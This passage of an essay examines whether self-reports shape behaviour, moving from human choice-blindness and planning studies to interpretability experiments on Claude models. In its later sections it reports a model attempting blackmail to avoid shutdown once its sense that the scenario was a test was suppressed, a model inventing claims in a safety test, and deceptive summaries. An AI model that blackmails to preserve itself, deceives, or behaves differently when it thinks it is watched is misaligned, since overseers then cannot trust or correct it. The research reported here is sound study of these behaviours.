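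The cause of the action could not have reached the patient's speech in the normal way, so he almost certainly based his answer on what he was doing and what would explain it, as in the fourth pattern. The case shows that a person can give a sincere and fluent explanation without access to the cause, and not notice that anything is missing. It doesn't show that Mary does the same, because the patient's surgery had cut the route that a monitoring mechanism would need.

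The patient's answer could also have affected what he did next. If he had gone on to buy a Coke, saying "I'm going to get a Coke" might have been one of the reasons he went to the vending machine, even though it was wrong about why he stood up.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to produce false reports in people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once on only 13% of the 354 swapped trials. Counting every sign of suspicion, including those in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to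 no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, so they can't have been describing their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. So people sometimes still gave their original reasons after the swap.

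Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. Johansson and colleagues suggest that on a radical reading, confabulation might be normal and accurate reporting the exception. The similarity doesn't establish that, because confabulated reports could be rare even if they look just like accurate ones. People may also have understood the question as asking what was attractive about the face in front of them, which they could answer honestly whichever face they had picked.

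The participants may have known more than they said. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a version of the experiment run in Argentina. People were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration. The researchers call this unconscious detection. If they are right, some trace of the original answer affected people's confidence without appearing in their explanations.

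### Reports made at the time

Psychologists who use verbal reports usually ask people to think aloud rather than give their reasons. Somebody multiplying 24 by 6 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two" as she does it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably say what is passing through their attention, as long as they do so immediately and don't try to explain it. If the experimenter waits, people have to rely on memory, and if the experimenter asks why they did something, they have to speculate.

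This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson less directly than it may seem, since they acknowledged that they hadn't interrupted anybody mid-process or told people to pay attention to their thinking. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* nevertheless presents the two pairs as typical of polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson described their evidence as consistent with the most pessimistic view of people's reports, while Ericsson and Simon wanted such reports to become an important source of data again.

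Whether talking changes the thinking it is supposed to reveal seems to depend on what people are asked to say. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons of people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, though it tended to slow them down. Having to describe or explain their thinking improved their performance. So thinking aloud seems to fit the second pattern, in which the same process causes both the words and the answer. Explanations fit the third, at least in part, because producing them changed what people did next.

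Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested a middle case. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to their choices. The researchers also estimated this from the choices.

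For an average participant, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The average prediction from 147 decision scientists was 0.44, and only 3 of them predicted 0.80 or higher. People were less good at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, while about 17% would have done so by chance.

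Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights from each participant's choices. These observers did worse than the participants, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people are generally no better than observers at explaining their own decisions. The stimuli were also very different, because people looking at homes expect size to matter, while few people looking at stockings expect their position to matter. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that reports would be more accurate when the causes were obvious and plausible.

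People could report their reasons more accurately than observers do without detecting those reasons directly. Someone who silently complained about the traffic every few trials would have evidence that no observer had, and Carruthers would expect her to use it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests testing whether training in something unrelated to the choices, such as mindfulness meditation, makes reports more accurate. If it did, better theories about oneself would be a less likely explanation.

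The accuracy of these reports also doesn't show whether words affected the choices. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Some may have said to themselves "go for the biggest" and then followed that rule, so their words helped to cause the choices they later described. Others may have noticed, and reported just as accurately, a preference that would have been the same if they had never put it into words.

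### Saying what one will do

Saying what you intend to do could affect whether you do it. Peter Gollwitzer studied if-then statements of intention, such as "If it's six o'clock, then I'll go for a run". In a typical experiment, all participants have the same goal, and a randomly chosen half also decide when, where and how they will act on it. The plan is supposed to work by linking a situation to an action in advance, so that the person doesn't have to remember or decide when the time comes.

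In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. In 2024 Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published an analysis of 642 tests, which found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Combining studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend to publish their successes, so large single experiments are a useful check.

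David Nickerson and Todd Rogers ran an experiment with 287,228 people during the 2008 US presidential primaries. Callers asked some people only whether they intended to vote. They also asked others what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Among the people reached, adding the planning questions increased turnout by 4.1 percentage points, while the question about intentions alone had no significant effect. The planning questions helped only in homes with one eligible voter, perhaps because people who live with other voters tend to make such plans anyway.

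In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues reported that asking a small group of students to predict whether they would vote greatly increased their turnout. A larger replication in 2003 found no such effect. In 2016 Chantelle Wood and her colleagues combined 116 tests of many behaviours and found that such questions had a small positive effect on average. The evidence that making a specific plan changes behaviour is considerably stronger than the evidence for prediction alone.

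Somebody who answers "at eight, on my way to work" may not have had that intention until the caller asked. Her answer would then be inaccurate as a report of an existing intention, but it would create the intention it describes. The random assignment in these experiments shows that getting a person to state a plan can change what she does. It doesn't show that the English words cause the change, because she could have formed the same plan silently, or in Mentalese, while she was answering. The same problem arose for Mary when she accepted the sentence "The juice has gone off".

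### Defending an answer one never gave

Reports about the past can also affect later attitudes, but evidence of this can easily be misleading. In a classic experiment, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher the second time and the rejected one lower. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. The first ratings are imprecise, and the choice shows which object the person liked slightly more all along, so the second ratings agree with the choice.

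One solution is to study choices that don't express a preference. Researchers have tried this with young children who chose without seeing the options and with capuchin monkeys who only seemed to have a choice, but those experiments had other problems. If the monkeys really did come to prefer what they thought they had chosen, then preferences can change in this way without anyone saying anything.

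Choice blindness also avoids the problem. People come to defend an option they rejected, so any shift towards it can't be an old preference reappearing. Choice blindness is also the closest thing in this research to changing a report while leaving the earlier choice alone. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used swapped faces, people's preferences changed soon afterwards, but the change had disappeared a week later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered a memory questionnaire after experimenters had altered some of their earlier statements. When they hadn't noticed the alteration, 68% of their answers moved towards the altered version, while only 19% of their answers to unaltered questions changed at all.

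Results for political opinions are mixed. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed people's survey answers to favour the opposing coalition, then asked them to explain their views. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some expressed different voting intentions afterwards. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. Its explanation, that people inferred their own attitudes from their supposed answers, resembles Carruthers's theory.

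Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such changes last and whether giving reasons makes them larger. In their first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these, picked at random, to the other side of the scale. Everyone read out each proposal and said whether they agreed with it, and half also had to explain why. They could correct an answer by pressing a button, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones.

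A few minutes later, participants rated the proposals again on paper. For answers they had failed to correct, their ratings had moved an average of about 24 points towards the false answer. A week later the shift was still about 13 points, and 41% of these ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original view, compared with 12% for unaltered answers.

Among people who accepted a false answer, the immediate shift was about 20 points for those who only stated the position and about 29 for those who also defended it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons strengthened the effect, and they report the same result in a second experiment with 232 people. But this comparison leaves out everyone who corrected the tablet. In the first experiment, people who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers, 53% against 44%. If having to explain an answer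 helped people with firm opinions notice the mistake, those who still accepted it would have been easier to shift from the start. When the researchers included the corrected answers, giving reasons added only 3 points, which could easily have been chance.

In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found that people who freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion did not reliably change their minds more than people who had to write it. Psychologists had long believed that they would. However, people who wrote against their own opinion did shift towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a view therefore seems to make people more favourable to it, even if feeling that they chose to argue for it adds little.

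The evidence that altering answers shifted later ratings is stronger than the evidence that giving reasons added to the shift, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. Even with the corrected answers included, altering an answer shifted later ratings by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week. Since everybody stated the false position aloud, the experiment can't separate the effect of saying it from the effect of seeing it on the screen. A person who looked at the tablet and said "I agree with that to some extent" was wrong about the answer she had given. A week later, for about two in five of the altered answers that people had not corrected, the false report had come to fairly describe which side they were on.

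## Whether language models' self-reports affect what they do

If Mary says that she went to the kitchen because she wanted juice, nobody can go back, change her desire and see whether she says something else. Researchers can do this with a language model by running the same conversation twice, altering the network's activity in one run, and comparing what the model says and does. They can also change the model's words without changing the earlier activity. So they can test fairly directly whether a state causes a report, an action or both, and whether the report causes anything later.

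### What happens to a word once a model has written it

A language model breaks text into words and pieces of words, which engineers call "tokens" (philosophers use the term differently). It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a model writes "I want to be careful here", those words become part of the input it uses to compute the rest of the text.

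The words are therefore certain to affect the network's activity, which isn't true of the loudspeaker on the refrigerator machine. But they may not change what the model writes next, and any change may not depend on their meaning. Each extra word gives the model another pass through its layers, so writing "Let me think about this" might improve its answer just by allowing more computation. Later positions can also use the vectors at earlier positions, not only the words there. A model could compute an answer, write a reason for it, and then get the answer from the vectors that came before the reason, without using the reason.

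An experimenter can change the words a model writes to test whether its action depends on their exact wording, their meaning, or only the extra computation that comes with writing them. Suppose a model writes "The shop is closed, so I'll order online." If replacing the first clause with "The store isn't open" leads to the same action but "The shop is open" doesn't, the exact wording doesn't matter. If equally long nonsense also leads to that action, the extra computation probably explains the effect.

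### Agents that keep notes

Programs called agents use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model chooses, adds the result to its input, and prompts the model for the next step. The agent may also save notes in a file and add them to the model's input later.

Suppose an agent that does Mary's shopping has saved the note "Mary is out of juice. Order some on Friday." If somebody changes "juice" to "milk" on Thursday, we would expect the agent to order milk. If the program starts the model afresh each day, only the note carries this information from Thursday to Friday. The note would then be a cause of the order, just as the marks in the refrigerator machine's boxes cause it to open the door.

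There is a simple argument that such an agent has beliefs and desires. The note does what a sentence in Fodor's belief box is supposed to do. It records something Mary said, combines with the agent's goal to produce an order, and would disappear if she told the agent she had bought juice. The note is in English and a neural network processes it, so Fodor's theory of processing wouldn't apply, but the argument doesn't depend on that theory.

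Schwitzgebel's account of belief requires a wider range of dispositions. If the program shows the model this note only when the agent is shopping, the agent might suggest a cocktail with orange juice an hour later. It would then have only some of the dispositions that go with believing that Mary is out of juice. The agent's designers could fix this by always giving the model all its notes, so this is an objection to some agents and not to the general idea.

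A more serious problem is that a model doesn't always rely on what is in its input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test in which an auditor gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results, according to which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies how models work inside. In its reply, the model ignored the results and reported invented progress by the team. While it was processing the results, the researchers' method for reading its internal activity picked out words such as "fake" and "injection". The claim that the team had been disbanded was in the model's input, but the model was not treating it as a belief. An agent's notes are better candidates for beliefs, but only if the agent acts on them.

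It is also unclear what would have the beliefs. The same network with a different file might be trying to sell Mary milk, so if anything wants to buy her juice, it is presumably the whole agent, including the file.

### Reasoning on the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 might write 21, then 42, then 49. An experimenter could change the 42 to 52 and let the model continue. If it answers 59, it used the written number. If it answers 49, it got there some other way. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that disturb written reasoning, according to Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026).

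Another kind of test adds something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such additions could bias models' written reasoning, and Szeider takes this to show that the reasoning isn't always responsible for the answer. This doesn't quite follow, because if a hint in favour of answer B leads a model to write a bad argument for B, the argument may still cause the model to answer B. A model that doesn't mention the hint has left out part of the explanation, like the shopper who didn't know why one pair of stockings felt softer to her. To find out whether the argument affected the answer, an experimenter has to change the argument and leave the hint in place.

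Gurnee and colleagues have indirect evidence that a model's written steps can affect its answers. They suppressed some of the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses in multi-step reasoning and gave it school maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The most natural explanation is that the model used the written numbers in place of those it could no longer keep track of internally. The researchers didn't alter the written steps, so they didn't rule out that the extra computation helped.

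Models can also reason without writing anything. When Opus 4.5 had to give the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 straight away, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in its internal activity in successively later layers. If a model can reach an answer this way, an explanation it writes afterwards could be wrong. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, and its answer had little to do with the method it had used. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to choice blindness in people.

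### Noticing a planted thought

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. His method was to put a known state into the network and see whether the model reported it:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", and record its activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activity for many other words. What remains is a vector for bread.
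3. Start a new conversation and tell the model that researchers may have injected a thought into its activity.
4. Add the bread vector to the activity in one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

When Lindsey injected a concept, such as bread, into Claude Opus 4.1's activations at the best layer and strength, the model both noticed the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The model had to say whether it had noticed anything before it named the concept, so it can't have detected the injection by reading its own mention of the concept.

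The injected vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers no, which suggests that they didn't just make it more likely to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because that let it talk about bread. In a version where it could choose a topic to talk about if it detected nothing, its success rate was still 18%.

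He requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, rather than running through what the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just being inclined to say "bread". The experiment provides good evidence that the first three requirements are met, but he admits that the evidence for the last is indirect.

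The ability is very limited. Even Opus 4.1 failed on about four trials in five, and when asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave signs of introspection on 2 of 50 trials. Models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants did no better than chance. The models may have made up other details in the successful reports, such as a claim that the thought felt intense.

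These experiments show that a state can cause a report. They don't show that the report then affects anything, or that the model reports naturally arising states as well as it reports planted ones.

Lindsey reversed the usual choice blindness procedure. He made a model's reply consist of an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the vector for "bread" into its activity before the word, the model became more likely to say that it had meant it, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. The people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen seem to have accepted the outcome in front of them, whereas the model's answer depended partly on a false record of what it had been about to say.

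### Reports that change with the wording

A few words in a model's instructions can also change its report. Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a system rejected all the data they submitted and gave a different reason each time. At every step they had to describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs they could use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state to a baseline, and in others one that checked whether the system was working. Neither tool made the task easier.

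After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. After they used the status tool, ratings fell by only 0.08 for GPT-5.1 and not at all for Opus 4.5. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the whole effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

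Szeider concludes that these reports are no guide to how a task is going. That seems right, but they might still have accurately described something else. The text changed even though the task didn't, and new text changes a network's activity. Similarly, somebody who takes a sugar pill for a headache may really feel better. Szeider accepts that the reports may faithfully follow a state that words can manipulate.

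Part of the fall in ratings may have come from the reset tool's description, which told models to use it when they noticed strain. A model that chose the tool may have given a high rating to match, and its next rating would then have been lower anyway. This can't be the full explanation, because ratings were also lower overall in runs with the tool.

The ratings may have affected what the models did next, since each one became part of the text. A model that had just written "frustrated, 6" might have been more likely to use the reset tool. To find out, someone would have to change the 6 to a 2 and see whether the model chose a different tool.

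An anonymous workshop paper, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), raises a more general problem. Suppose a model correctly says how it would answer a question if it were angry. It might have some access to the state it would be in, or it might be guessing from the prompt. Its answers in one setting alone can fit both explanations equally well.

The paper tested this on small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, three families of models with public weights. Researchers pushed each model's activity towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers. They then asked the same model, without any push, to predict its answers under one emotion, but showed it example answers produced under another. Its predictions shifted towards the emotion in the examples. The shift largely disappeared when the model had to identify that emotion and did so correctly.

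The size of the effect is less impressive. The researchers scored each prediction by its word overlap with the wrong answer minus its overlap with the right one. With no examples, this score was between −0.025 and −0.012, and the wrong examples raised it to between 0.030 and 0.114. The models' real answers in the right state scored between about −0.96 and −0.75. Even without misleading examples, then, the predictions were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, and there was little self-knowledge for the examples to disrupt. The models were also predicting what they would say in a state they weren't in, which differs from reporting a current state. Lindsey's experiment avoids the guessing problem because the prompt was the same whether or not he injected anything.

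### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it did. A small change to a vector in a middle layer changes the final vectors at that position and later ones, which determine the words the model is likely to write. The researchers measured this effect in 1,000 samples of text and took the average:

J = average of (change in a final vector ÷ small change in the middle vector)

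J is a matrix, and each layer has its own. A model already has another matrix, W, that turns final vectors into scores for words. Apart from some rescaling, the researchers could therefore score every word for a middle vector h by calculating

W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one particular sentence. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares such states with thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, such as a plan about where to go shopping.

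Each word has a direction, so the researchers could swap one word for another. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a vector was (5, 1, 3). The swap would exchange the first two numbers and give (1, 5, 3). Real directions usually aren't at right angles, so the calculation is more complicated, but the swap still leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

| Swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Task | Output before | Output after |
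|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer for rugby | Name the sport it has thought of | Soccer | Rugby |
| Spider for ant | Say how many legs the animal that spins webs has | 8 | 6 |
| Spanish for French | Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French |
| Spanish for French | Continue the same passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Numbers in the forties for sixties | Say how many characters are in a line | 46 | 65 |
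| Numbers in the forties for sixties | Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Normal line breaks | Normal line breaks |

Unsurprisingly, the swaps changed what the model reported, since the method selects states that affect which words it says. The spider result is more interesting because the word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer. On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, a swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

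Swapping the animals worked best in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, as we would expect if the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the swap changed the answer without affecting any reasoning.

These word-like states are a small part of what a model represents. The researchers split a model's vector for a concept, such as rugby, into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The difference was smaller for reasoning with a hidden step, at 61% against 28%. When the researchers also kept the relevant word directions at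 their original values, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions.

In the two experiments on text, the model's report does not match its behaviour. The model says that the passage is in French but goes on writing Spanish. It evidently has the information about the language in more than one form, and uses one form to answer questions and another to continue the text. A model that said "I am writing in French" after such a swap would be reporting a real internal state, but not the one that guided its writing.

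Reports and actions can also share a cause. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and then chose between A and B. Words about repeating were active in the model when A had made it happy, and words about switching were active when A had made it sad. Swapping them reversed the model's choice. In another experiment, the model read e-mails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

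The same internal states therefore influenced both what the model wrote about its situation and what it did. They may have influenced its actions partly through what it wrote, since a model that has written "this is a test" has those words in its input when it produces its next action. Removing the sentence and leaving the internal states alone would show how much the writing affected the model's actions.

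Dehaene and Naccache want to know whether these states also represent how confident a model is. If changing the represented confidence changed both the model's stated confidence and how often it declined to answer, that would be evidence of another shared cause.

Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models, so outside checks are important. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar work at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

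### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with the same states it uses for reports, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks for a report. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model to answer with a short reflection that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They trained it only on the reflections, not on how to continue the tasks.

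The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. Its average score for dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, it played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead people, and its score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

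The model wrote no reflections during the tests, so reading its own words can't explain the improvement. After training, its internal representations of words such as "ethical" and "truth" were more active. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the dishonesty score rose back to 0.22. The deception score rose only to 0.23, and the same procedure also made the untrained model more deceptive, so that test is weaker evidence that these representations caused the improvement.

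The model's disposition to make the report changed together with its behaviour, and at least for the agent's summary, both seem to have changed for the same reason. The report itself didn't cause the behaviour, because the model never made it.

### A list of words or a sentence

These states resemble the words of Mentalese more than its sentences. One piece of evidence is that the same state can serve different purposes. The researchers replaced France with China while the model answered questions about the country's capital, main language and continent, and all the answers changed to suit China. In 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the predicted answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

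But a list of words can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Gurnee and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that models may arrange the words in a way their method can't detect. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS, such as moving "polite" from one noun to another, suggest that models can represent such arrangements. But nobody has shown that the states Gurnee and colleagues found are the parts of those arrangements.

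The readout can be misleading even as a list of words. When a model read 80 unrelated words, only about six were active at any time. When it read a list of animals, nearly all of them soon became active, including ones it hadn't reached yet. The model was probably representing the general topic of animals, so "whale" could appear in the readout without the model representing whales in particular.

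Dehaene and Naccache are more optimistic about symbols. They think people have something close to a symbolic language of thought, which the brain implements in continuous activity. They would expect such a system to have a few very active directions and many nearly inactive ones, as the models do. This pattern is some evidence of discrete words, but it isn't evidence for or against grammar.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, suggest that a better method might find separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. These would be enough to distinguish "the dog chased the man" from "the man chased the dog", but they would be a little further from Fodor's theory, in which the same symbol, DOG, occurs in both thoughts.

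### Preferences and moral status

Suppose the refrigerator machine's loudspeaker plays the words "Please don't unplug me." The request is very weak evidence that the machine prefers to stay on if it is just a recording unconnected to the rest of the machine. It is much better evidence if the state that produces it also makes the machine move away from anyone who reaches for the plug. Even then, the machine might be wrong about what it is avoiding, and it might not feel anything.

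One way to test a model's stated preferences is to see what it does after it appears to have chosen differently. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they began a new reply for it with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, and it never switched back to arguing for the one it had preferred. When they inserted factual errors, or choices that plainly didn't suit the person in the question, it argued for them only 3% of the time.

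The written choice therefore had a large effect on what the model said next, and the model's arguments didn't show which option it had earlier said it preferred. That preference might have been shallow, but people in choice blindness experiments also defend options they rejected. The original preference may have left a trace, since the word "BUT" became much more active inside the model just after an unwanted choice than after a preferred one. The researchers didn't test whether this activity had any effect, so it may have had none.

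Szeider's experiment allows a rough comparison between reports and choices. When Grok 4, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reset tool, they rated their strain at 4 or more on average. They used it about three times as often as other runs of the same models used the status tool. GPT-5.1 rated its strain at about 2 on average and used the two tools about equally often. So the models that reported more strain also seemed more inclined to choose relief. But the comparison covers only four models, no run offered a choice between the two tools, and the reset tool's description could have prompted both the ratings and the choices. A report would be better evidence of a preference if it stayed the same when the wording changed and predicted what the model chose when the choice meant giving something up.

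A preference of this kind wouldn't show that a model is conscious. Butlin and colleagues rely on a distinction that Block drew in 1995. A state is access conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, action and reports. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. They think that Gurnee and colleagues have found some states with the features of access, but that it is less clear whether these form a single system like the one some neuroscientists believe is responsible for consciousness in people. They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that research on the inner workings of language models has found so far, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models have any experiences. (Dehaene and Naccache think that an explanation of access would leave nothing further to explain, but they point out that Claude has no body and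 no lasting memory of its conversations.)

Models' descriptions of their own experience add little to this evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word-like states in three Claude models, the models still wrote fluently about what was going on in them, but much more mechanically. The descriptions therefore depend on the same internal states as the models' reasoning. But suppression had the same effect when the models described how a person would feel on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Models seem to produce descriptions of experience in much the same way whether they are writing about themselves or about an imaginary person, whose feelings they certainly aren't reporting.

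Butlin and colleagues suggest that access consciousness could itself be morally significant, even in a system without phenomenal consciousness. On that view, what a model can report and act on would affect how people should treat it, even if its reports about its feelings were wrong.
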